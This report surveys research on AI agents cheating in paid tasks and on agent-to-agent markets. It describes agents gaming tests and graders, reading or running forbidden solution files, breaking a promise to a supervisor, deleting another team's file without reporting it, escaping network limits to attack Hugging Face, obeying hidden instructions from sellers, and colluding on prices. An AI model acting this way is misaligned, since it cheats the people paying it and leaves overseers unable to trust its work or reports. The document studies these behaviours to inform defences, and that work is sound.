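A sponsor can check an agent's work with automated tests, a second AI model acting as a judge, or a person's approval. Suppose an online shop owner offers $500 to fix a bug that lets customers use the same discount code twice, and supplies ten tests that all use the code SAVE10. An agent could pass them by blocking a second use of SAVE10 and doing nothing about other codes.

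A judge model that reads the program should catch this, but it could easily miss a subtler fault. The program might mark a discount code as used when the customer opens the checkout page instead of when the payment goes through. It would look tidy and pass the tests, since every test completes a purchase. But a customer whose card fails would lose the discount, and nothing in the job description would prompt the judge to check for failed payments.

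The owner then tries the same discount code on two purchases, and the shop refuses the second discount. People are good at noticing faults that nobody wrote a test for, such as a payment button that has moved off the screen. But this owner can't read code and doesn't think to try a card that fails, so the work passes all three checks.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI released in February 2025, measures how much AI agents could earn from real freelance jobs. It has 1,488 software jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total. In about half, the agent writes code and earns the original fee if the program passes tests that operate it as a user would. In the others, the agent chooses between freelancers' proposals and earns the fee if it picks the one the client's manager picked. The best model at the time earned about $400,000.

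The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released that October, uses human evaluators to judge whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work. The best agent at the time passed on 2.5% of its 240 projects, which cover fields such as architecture and video. Both results are old, and these projects were harder than the first set, so the difference doesn't show how much stricter people are than tests.

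The SWE-Lancer jobs came from a company that publishes its code, so many of the original fixes are public. An agent that found one could copy it and pass the tests without solving the problem itself. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, and a similar worry arose in the dispute over MLE-bench.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

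Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scorer, reached a goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A careless employee might do the same, so the cheating rates include poor judgment as well as attempts to fool a scorer.

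The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the best models is uncertain. But the difference between the best and worst models is much too large to be due to chance.

A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports results for four models on two older benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so no program that follows them can pass, all four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming problems, none cheated on more than 2%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a case where Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early set of tasks. A sponsor should therefore measure cheating on jobs like its own before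 relying on a published rate.

AI agents also cheat outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labeled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't show how often agents cheat, because users rarely post about jobs that went well and can't report cheating they didn't notice.

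### What clearer instructions change

Roth and colleagues also built a test that records cheating without a judge. For each of 89 programming and computer administration tasks, they put the solution and tests in a folder the agent could open. Software logged every access to those files. It did not detect other kinds of cheating, so the results are minimum estimates of how much cheating occurred.

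With no extra instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened solution or test files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning to avoid unintended shortcuts reduced this to 15.9%, and a warning about leaked information reduced it to 5.7%. When the instructions told the agent not to open these files, it never did.

The first figure is hard to interpret as cheating. The note in the folder, as quoted in the study, explains what the files are for but does not explicitly forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. A human freelancer who found such a folder might also assume the client meant to share it.

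The behavior of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to excuse. The general warning raised its rate of using the files from 47.7% to 59.8%, and it still used them in 16.3% of tasks after being told not to read anything in the folder. In one run under the same instruction, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 executed the solution file, then wrote in its reasoning that the rule prohibited reading the files but not running them.

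Defining a single phrase in a task can greatly change how an agent does it. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's Astra model to show its ability at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on one's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the program in none of five attempts. Five is a small sample, but even if the model still used the program half the time, there would be only a 3% chance of seeing no uses in five attempts. Much of the apparent cheating was therefore probably a disagreement over a vague rule. However, the model did not disclose in any of the first 20 attempts that it had used a chess program, and a client would want to know that.

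Threats are less reliable. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Adding a list of forbidden acts and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the test system, which a sponsor may find harder to notice.

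### How one accepted cheat spreads

Almost every contest's rules say what will be accepted, and that statement can itself encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it, and an agent could report the fault instead. In one experiment, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did. Sponsors can't omit such a statement, because contestants need to know what earns the prize. But a sponsor could add that reporting a faulty test also counts as success.

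Agents also copied each other's cheats. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though it was almost always marked as rejected. A rejected entry can still show others how to pass the test. Platforms that publish entries so contestants can check the judging, as Topcoder does, may need to fix the test before publishing them.

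Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one comparison, 54 of 84 agents cheated without a warning, and 18 of 84 cheated after a teammate named the faulty test and the rule against exploiting it. Results also varied greatly by model. The figures above are mostly for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it had seen an accepted cheat.

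Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the trick spread to other agents within 27 minutes. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter reported the cheating (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). A contest could use such reports, although agents competing for a prize would have a reason to make false ones.

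### What stronger tests change

Many existing tests are easy to game. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. They found working cheats for 409 of the tasks (22%), and for 53% of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark.

The researchers then developed an automatic way to repair tests:

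1. Move the tests to a separate environment and copy in only the agent's finished files, so that the agent can't alter the tests.
2. Have one model look for a way to pass without doing the task.
3. Have another model repair the weakness it finds.
4. Keep the repair only if known honest solutions still pass and a new agent can still solve the task.
5. Repeat from the second step until the first model finds no more cheats or the budget runs out.

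They tested this on 102 tasks, using stronger models than the one that made the repairs. When told to cheat, GPT-5.6 Sol originally succeeded in 43.5% of attempts. Moving the tests reduced this to 19.9%, and the repairs reduced it to 7.8%. When it worked honestly, it succeeded in 90.5% of attempts before the repairs and 92.5% after. The results for Claude Opus 5 were similar, with successful cheating falling from 69.9% to 12.1%.

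Agents without such instructions would cheat less often, so these percentages measure how easy the tests are to fool. The repaired tests worked less well when the agents could read them, with GPT-5.6 Sol still cheating successfully in 49.3% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 63.1%.

A stricter test can also reject good work. In one variation, Zeng and colleagues repaired each test only once and skipped the checks in the fourth step. The share of honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 that passed fell from 94.4% to 83.0%. On a freelance platform, a drop that size would deny payment to about one in eight honest contestants who would otherwise have earned it.

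Automatic repair makes the most sense for a platform that uses similar tests thousands of times. The shop owner with one $500 job would probably do better to ask someone for a few more tests, including one where the card fails.

### How far to trust a model judge

A judge model costs much less than an expert and can assess work that no test can score, such as a written report. In a 2023 study, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 and human evaluators which of two chatbot answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the evaluators 85% of the time, and the evaluators agreed with each other 81% of the time. Agreement on everyday questions is only weak evidence that a judge model could assess a building plan or a legal contract, where a serious error may be hard to see.

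The same study found that some judges favored longer answers, even when the added text only rephrased what was already there. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model rated the padded version higher about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. GPT-4 also seemed to rate its own answers more highly than people did, but the researchers had too little data to confirm a bias. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognizing their own writing favored it more strongly. Using a judge from a different developer reduces this risk, but models with similar training may still prefer the same kinds of answers and miss the same errors.

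Contestants can also tailor their work to the judge instead of the sponsor's needs. In another 2024 study, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed that a program could win 86.5% of comparisons on a popular AI-judged benchmark by giving every question the same irrelevant reply. Elastic's AI had a milder version of this problem when it treated confident bug reports as accurate without checking them. Newer judges are probably harder to fool, but a sponsor should still have them test an agent's claims instead of just reading them.

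Model judges are better at recognizing obvious cheating than subtle cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a model judge with human review of programming work and found the judge highly effective in clear cases. Hidden tests added little, probably partly because honest programs with errors also fail them, so a failure doesn't show that anyone cheated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates from an AI monitor as minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

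When cheating is rare, even an accurate judge can be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Suppose a judge catches 95% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest work. If an agent cheats in 62.8% of runs, the highest rate Gray Swan found, about 97% of the flagged runs are real cheats. If it cheats in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, only about 13% of the flagged runs are. So the more honest a sponsor's agents are, the more reason it has to have a person review each flagged run before refusing to pay.

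### Learning to please the checker

Developers train agents partly by giving them tasks and reinforcing whatever earns a high score from an automated grader. This can teach a model to do the task well, or to work out what the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training, all before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented articles and memos saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that company leaders want honesty, and the other on documents that reversed the two preferences.

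Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, in a task that required the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

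The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader would reward, even when that conflicted with what the company's leaders wanted. The researchers saw a similar trend with harmless programming style choices. These versions had no safety training and were tested only on certain kinds of tasks, so the results don't show how a finished product would behave.

If finished agents have some of the same tendency, a sponsor's brief may matter less than what the agent expects the check to reward. The shop owner could ask for a fix that works with every discount code and still get one built to pass the ten tests. An agent that is honest only because it expects someone to check its honesty might also stop being honest when it expects no check.

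### Whether penalties deter an agent

An AI agent may not weigh the payment against the risk of a fine the way a person can. It usually doesn't keep the money, and it may take a shortcut because similar shortcuts earned high scores in training. Neither a fine nor an account ban undoes that training, and the same model can keep working through thousands of other accounts.

Expecting a check can even make an agent behave worse. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, explain that many of the agents already had the answers they needed. They kept attacking to find ways to defeat a check they expected on how they had obtained those answers, but OpenAI's grader did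 not perform such a check.

Penalties can still deter cheating if they affect the agent's owner. Suppose an owner's agent does 1,000 jobs at $100 each and cheats on 5% of them. A more honest model would cheat on 1% and do the rest properly, but it would cost $3 more per job, or $3,000 in total. If sponsors catch half the cheats and refuse to pay for them, switching saves the owner 20 payments, or $2,000, which is less than the extra cost. A $100 fine for each caught cheat raises the saving to $4,000, so the owner has a reason to switch, unless they could avoid the fine by opening a new account. As with AI-written bug reports, an owner may also tolerate many rejections if each attempt costs almost nothing.

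Developers have a more direct remedy because they can change an agent's training. Gans and Holden argue that a developer can build in a much larger penalty than any person could pay, so rare audits could be enough. But this works only if the agent can't erase the evidence or predict the audits. If it can erase the evidence, the developer has to make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains from a violation, for example by giving it credit for stopping.

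It is uncertain how much agents differ from people in this respect. People also cheat for reasons other than money, as Bestpetting's pursuit of first place on Kaggle showed. Most of the models Kouremetis tested cheated less when the instructions threatened them with failure. But the same instructions listed what was forbidden, so the models may have responded to the clearer rules instead of the threat. Varying the size of a fine while keeping the rules the same would help separate the two explanations. The experiments by Vaid, Roth and Kouremetis gave agents no money to win or lose, so they are weak evidence about agents that make their own payment decisions.

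## Markets where AI agents hire and pay one another

Since early 2026, several markets have opened in which AI agents bid for tasks, do the work and collect payment. In some of these markets the sponsor is also an agent, so software may write the success criterion, choose the contestant, check the result and decide how much to pay.

### What the markets advertise

NEAR AI (2026), which announced its Agent Market in June, describes a typical sequence. A sponsor posts a task and a budget, and agents reply with a price and a delivery time. The sponsor picks one and puts the money in escrow, where neither side can spend it. The agent delivers the work with a hash, a short code calculated from the file. If the two sides disagree about quality, another AI agent hears both and rules on the dispute.

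A hash can show that nobody has altered the file since delivery, which settles disputes about what the agent delivered but not about whether the work was any good.

Other markets leave acceptance to a third party from the start. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for jobs on the Ethereum blockchain, an evaluator, which can be an AI agent, decides whether to pay the contestant or refund the sponsor. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, points out that a contestant could bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. A contestant could also register many evaluators and wait for the market to pick one. An evaluator that earns $2 for checking a $200 job would make as much from a $20 bribe as from ten honest checks.

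Some markets offer less protection. Agentverse has payments and a single star rating, but *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) lists no arbitration for failed work, no enforceable service guarantees and no check on who is behind an agent. According to *EpochX* (2026), a contestant on EpochX can split a task and hire others to do the parts. The sponsor may then have no contract with whoever caused a fault in the result.

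### How much trade is real

The best data on agents' spending come from x402, a payment system launched in May 2025 that lets software pay for data and online services. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million payments over 280 days on Base, a blockchain where many of these payments take place. The payments totaled $44.1 million and averaged about 32 cents each.

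At least 54% of that value was fictitious, because the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Only $187,861, about $670 a day, demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. The real total could be as high as $20.3 million, since much of the money went to unidentified recipients. Inflating the count cost very little, as with wash trading on Polymarket. Network fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $355,583, and the companies that relay the payments covered them.

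The number of registered agents is a similarly poor guide to activity. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a public registry of agents and their reviews that opened in January. By mid-May the registry had 173,473 registrations on three blockchains, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description and listed a service. On Base, the median agent in the payment data had received 70 cents.

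Neither study measures task markets directly, since most x402 payments are for things like data, and NEAR AI's announcement gives no trading figures. The documented trade in finished tasks is therefore even smaller than these numbers.

### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people for work such as taking photographs or delivering parcels. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 bounties publicly visible on February 20. Software had posted 99 of them, 47 through a connection designed for AI agents and 52 with keys that let any program use the site. One account posted 20 bounties, typically 28 seconds apart.

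The 99 sponsors that used programmatic channels may include people who wrote scripts to post bounties, and may exclude agents that used the ordinary website. Workers could not tell agents from people either, because the site labeled 300 of the 303 sponsors "human," including all 99.

Two researchers independently looked for abuse and found six kinds:

- creating online accounts in bulk
- impersonating someone, for example in job interviews at $60 an hour
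- gathering information about places or people
- faking social media engagement
- getting around login codes
- signing up for services to collect referral bonuses

The researchers then wrote seven simple screening rules, such as flagging any post that moved the conversation to an outside messaging service. The rules flagged 52 bounties, of which the researchers considered 51 abusive and one harmless. This result probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote them after labeling the same 303 posts. These counts are also hard to reconcile with the six categories, which contain only 35 bounties. But the rules need almost no resources to run, and the site could have used them to catch the crudest posts.

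Sponsors can also cheat workers. One of the researchers applied for a bounty, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot. The sponsor never accepted the application, so it got the follow without owing anything. Escrow does not protect a worker who does the task before the sponsor formally hires them.

### Diagon: trade with half the price guaranteed

With so little real trade to study, researchers have built artificial markets. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) tested a market of 25 agents, five running on each of five inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. The five agents on each model had different specialties, such as coding or data science. The 234 tasks came from existing benchmarks and included professional work, database questions and writing commands for software.

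Every agent was both a sponsor and a contestant. In each round it received tasks that it had to hire someone else to do:

1. Other agents submitted sealed bids, each with a price and a plan.
2. The sponsor chose one by price, plan and past record, or rejected them all.
3. The winner paid for the computing and did the work, choosing how powerful a model to use.
4. The sponsor inspected the result without seeing its benchmark score, then paid between half of the bid and the full amount.

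The researchers set the value of each contract with a formula:

$$\text{value} = 10 \times \frac{5 \times \text{usual computing cost}}{\text{usual success rate}}$$

The 10 is there because each contract covered ten similar tasks, since a single task was worth too little to pay for the bidding and checking. If a task usually costs 10 cents and succeeds half the time, the contract is worth $10. A contestant that does the work for less than the sponsor pays keeps the difference.

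The researchers ran the market ten times, for 24 rounds each, and compared it with a version in which agents did their own tasks. With trade, the surplus per completed task (the value of the work minus its computing cost) was 1.58 times as high. The quality of completed work was also higher, and wealth was more evenly spread. Such gains are to be expected, because an agent that is bad at coding can hire one that is good at it. The exact ratio depends on the researchers' choice to value work at five times its usual cost.

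But sponsors underpaid for 14% of adequate work, paying less than 95% of the bid for work that scored at least 0.5 out of 1. They could recognize excellent work and complete failures, but for work that scored between 0 and 0.5, payment had little to do with quality (a correlation of 0.16). The guarantee of half the bid limits contestants' losses. Even if every underpaid contestant received only that half, someone who bid $10 would get an average of $9.30 for adequate work, and could make up the loss by bidding $10.75. Without the guarantee, the same sponsors could have paid nothing. But the guarantee also pays half the bid to a contestant that delivers rubbish.

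Agents with a better record of paying others tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that reputation discourages underpayment. That may be right, but the correlation could also arise because richer agents can better afford to pay in full, or because some models are better at both judging work and making money.

When the researchers then told agents which family of models each trading partner belonged to, trade between families fell sharply, and neither quality nor wealth improved. The drop in trade is a loss in a market whose benefits come from hiring agents with different strengths. Telling agents to be honest or cooperative did not consistently reduce payment problems.

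In the standard market, a copy of the richest agent replaced the poorest every six rounds. Replacing three agents every three rounds lowered both quality and wealth. That is 24 replacements in 24 rounds, nearly as many as there are agents. Quality and wealth may have fallen because few agents lasted long enough to benefit from a good record or learn whom to trust, but the experiment did not test this.

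### AI-Work: how reputation, pay and prices interact

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar built a market called AI-Work for *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2026), a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The platform chooses winners by price and reputation, with some randomness.

Each agent has a separate reputation for each type of task. After a job with quality *y*, from 0 to 1, the platform updates a total for good work, *r*, and a total for bad work, *s*, then calculates the reputation *R*:

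$$r' = \lambda r + y \qquad s' = \lambda s + (1-y) \qquad R = \frac{r' + Wa}{r' + s' + W}$$

Here λ reduces the weight of old jobs, *a* is the average for all agents, and *W* sets how much that average counts. The researchers' first test of the market used λ = 0.85 and *W* = 1. Suppose the average is 0.6. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.60, and one job of quality 0.9 raises it to

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.6}{0.9 + 0.1 + 1} = 0.75$$

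A veteran agent whose work has always scored 0.9 has a reputation of 0.86. If it fails one job completely, its reputation drops to 0.74, slightly below that of the newcomer with a single success. The formula therefore lowers an agent's reputation quickly when its work suddenly gets worse, but a long record offers little protection against one unfair score.

Chiu and colleagues compared flat pay, where the winning agent receives its bid regardless of quality, with pay proportional to quality. Linking pay to quality raised the average benefit to sponsors from 0.31 to 0.66 on the study's scale. It also usually led agents to train more, though the effect varied with the reputation rules.

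However, AI-Work's platform measures quality exactly, while a real sponsor has to judge it, and Diagon's sponsors were bad at judging mediocre work. Quality-linked pay also gives the sponsor a reason to score harshly, since scoring a $100 job at 0.7 instead of 0.9 saves $20. Quality-linked pay works best when a reliable test or an independent judge sets the score.

In another comparison, the platform either kept winning bids secret or revealed them after each round. Revealing them reduced the average winning bid from 71% to 61% of the budget, and agents spent less time training. A sponsor with one job benefits from the lower price, but sponsors who keep hiring may get worse results later if agents don't improve. Some low bids may also be mistakes, since *MarketBench* (2026) found that agents don't know enough about their own costs and abilities to bid well.

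A human freelancer can take only a few jobs at a time, but an owner can run many copies of a successful agent at once. In a simulation of 100 agents that acted at random, inequality reached 0.70 when agents could take many jobs and there was only one type of job, on a scale from 0 (all agents get equal shares) to 1 (one agent gets everything). With 64 types of job, each with its own reputation, it fell to 0.24. Since these agents had no strategy, reputation and the ability to take many jobs are enough to concentrate work. A cap on jobs per agent would help only if the owner could not open more accounts.

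### What simulated markets leave out

AI-Work's main experiments generated quality from each agent's skill level, so no agent could submit poor work that looked good. The model also has no disputes, false reviews or secret agreements between agents. Diagon's agents did real tasks, but Diagon saved the results and reused them when the same combination of task, model and skill recurred, so contestants had little room to find new ways to fool their sponsors. Neither market had outside criminals or owners who could lose real money.

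These experiments can show which way a rule change shifts behavior, which is useful to know before opening a market, but not how common fraud would be, how large the gains from trade would be, or whether a rule would still work when people try to get around it.

Attackers can manipulate even an agent's choice of bid. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation with 100 customers and 300 businesses, most models strongly preferred the first offer they received. Some businesses hid instructions in their messages, and three models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to those businesses. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Newer models are probably harder to fool, but a sponsor's agent still has to read text written by contestants who can gain by misleading it.

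### The price of a new name

An agent with a bad record can come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (1998), in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem among people on the early internet. If new names are free and newcomers are treated like everyone else, a cheat can start again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have built a record. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, but Friedman and Resnick proved that, in their model, no other arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation while names remain replaceable.

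AI-Work's formulas can show how large these dues might be. Apart from the randomness, its standard setting ranks bids by

$$R^{0.6} \times \left(\frac{\text{budget}}{\text{bid}}\right)^{0.4}$$

For a job with a $100 budget, the veteran with a reputation of 0.86 can ask for the full amount. The newcomer, with a reputation of 0.60, has to bid about $58 to tie. If it does good work, it can bid $81 for the next job, then $89, $92 and $94. Starting again under a new name therefore costs the veteran about $85 in lower bids over five jobs. But a veteran that fails three jobs in a row drops to 0.56, below the newcomer's score, so a new name is immediately worth more than the old one.

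Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modeled the choice between keeping a good record and cashing it in. In simplified form, an agent gains by cheating once and starting again when

$$E > (V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}) + K + S$$

where *E* is the amount it can take, *V* is the future profit from the old or new record, *K* is the cost of starting again, and *S* is any deposit it loses. With dues of about $85 and no deposit, an agent that can take three $100 payments at once and deliver nothing comes out ahead. Escrow reduces *E*, because the agent first has to get the work past a check.

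A better record gives an agent more to lose by cheating, but also more to gain, because sponsors trust it with more money. Larger deposits make cheating less attractive, but they also make honest work more expensive and may lead an honest agent to put less effort into it.

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers to test the effect of sellers changing identity. One dishonest agent controlled several of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. When a seller's share of positive reviews fell below 30%, the agent replaced it with a new one that started at 80%. The agent took less than 5% of revenue when it controlled three sellers and, depending on the buyers' model, 10% to 17% when it controlled nine.

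The buyers avoided most of the fraud even though nine of the 12 sellers were false. In a test with six false sellers, telling buyers to compare price, description and reputation cut the dishonest agent's share by about another 30%. But the market treated newcomers generously. Starting them well below 80% would have made a new identity less useful, but it would also have hurt honest sellers.

Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, which let sponsors trust newcomers but exclude people who expect to earn little. Another option is a free name that its owner cannot replace. An authority checks that each person gets only one, using encryption so that it doesn't learn which name belongs to whom. This works better for people than for agents, because one person may have good reasons to run 50 agents, and each could need its own record.

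### A good record with another model behind it

An owner can also replace the model behind an agent while keeping the agent's name and reputation. Suppose a strong model costs $20 per job and a weak one costs $2. The owner could use the strong model until the agent has an excellent reputation, then switch to the weak one and save $18 per job. AI-Work's formula gives the four most recent jobs almost half the weight in a long record, so the reputation would soon fall if sponsors noticed the lower quality. If they judge quality as poorly as Diagon's sponsors did, the reputation might take much longer to fall.

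The change can also be innocent. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) lists model updates among the things that weaken a track record. An update might make an agent better at programming but worse at translation without its owner knowing.

Some owners may not need to build a record, because identities on ERC-8004 are transferable tokens and a buyer gets an agent's reviews along with its name. Reviews are also cheap to fake. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one perfect review, at a median cost of $0.0027 on Base, would lift the median rated agent above 90 out of 100. At least 98.7% of the reviews on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or task.

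They also found that 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, belonged to groups whose first money came from a common source. That is suspicious, but it does not prove that one person controls each group, because, as Ling and colleagues point out, an honest company may fund wallets for many customers' agents from a single account. Requiring proof of payment would make false reviews more expensive, though an owner could still hire its own agent and so pay itself. Xiong and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting the influence of each owner instead of each address.

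### Tying agents to models and owners

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identifying an agent partly by fingerprints of its model and behavior, so that its name stays tied to the software it runs. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests watermarks that could prove which model an agent uses without revealing trade secrets. Either method could reveal that an owner has secretly switched to a cheaper model. But the same model can behave very differently with new instructions or tools, and an accurate fingerprint does not stop the owner from starting a second agent.

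Diagon's results are a reason not to show sponsors the model's name. A market could instead report only that the model has changed since the last 50 reviews, then give those reviews less weight. This would warn sponsors about a switch without encouraging them to trade only within their own model family.

Reputation also needs to reflect the kind of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) proposes keeping separate records for different tasks and noting how strictly each result was checked. An agent that has passed 500 automatic format checks would then look less reliable than one whose work experts have approved 500 times. However, an agent would start without a record whenever it tried a new field.

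Another approach is to limit how much false identities can steal. *AgentValve* (2026) lets agents set how much they are willing to risk on others they trust. If honest agents together extend $500 of trust to a group of accounts, the group can put at most $500 at risk, even if its owner adds a thousand more accounts. The limit protects sponsors without anyone having to identify the fakes, but an honest newcomer that nobody trusts yet can't get much work.

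None of these proposals makes anyone pay for the damage when an agent deletes a customer's files. Gatta and colleagues argue that reputation is a weaker deterrent when an agent has no lasting link to an accountable person or company. A market could verify each owner, keep one record for all of the owner's agents, and take compensation from a common deposit. Copying or renaming an agent would no longer erase its history.

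Owners are not always to blame, though. The developer may have trained the model badly, the sponsor may have written a vague task, or another contestant may have given the agent hidden instructions. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect assigning blame for failures to be a challenge. For small jobs, requiring the owner to pay up to a fixed amount, and letting them try to recover the money from the developer, would probably work better than investigating each case. But this rule would make some owners unwilling to offer agents for risky work, and verifying identities would shut out people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

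### Collusion between agents

Agents that meet repeatedly can also learn to stop competing. Two agents that bid for the same jobs might take turns, with one making a serious offer while the other asks for too much. Each would win fewer jobs by undercutting the other but earn more per job.

Most of the experiments so far concern prices for goods. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) had language-model agents set prices against each other and varied their number, model and patience, meaning how much they valued future profits. Collusion emerged without an explicit agreement:

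| Agents setting prices | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on the short term | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Three agents raised prices more than two did, but with five the effect almost disappeared. Mixing model sizes made little difference. Pairing a language model with an older type of pricing program, which learns by trial and error, prevented lasting collusion because the program did not respond to the other agent's signals.

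These results suggest that a sponsor should get at least five bids, preferably from different kinds of agents. But all five bidders may belong to one owner, who can tell them what to bid.

Replacing one of the agents may not stop the collusion either. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents learned to collude while it earned them a reward, and continued after the reward stopped, even when the researchers told them it had stopped. When the researchers replaced one partner, the remaining agent kept colluding. If the reward was still available, collusion formed again around that agent, even when the new partners used other models. Wiping all of the agents' memory ended the collusion, but wiping only part of it often did not. Collusion also ended when the researchers changed a rule the agents had been unable to follow into one they could.

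If a market bans one of two colluding bidders, the other may collude with a new partner. The market usually can't wipe the remaining agent's memory, because the memory belongs to the agent's owner. It can make collusion less profitable by changing which agents see each job and by removing requirements that no honest bidder can meet.

Competition can also go wrong in the opposite direction. In another Agent Bazaar experiment, five sellers set prices for a simulated year. Sellers running Gemini 3 Flash undercut each other until 87% went bankrupt, and the survivor then charged more than three times its cost. None of the sellers running Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their prices settled at about twice their cost. Each model had only three runs, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a pricing rule tested with one model may fail with another.

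Publishing winning bids lowered prices in AI-Work, where agents used the information to undercut their rivals. But two or three colluding agents could use the same information to check that everyone was keeping to their agreement. A market with few bidders would be safer if it hid the winning price from them and showed it to an independent auditor who looks for suspicious patterns.
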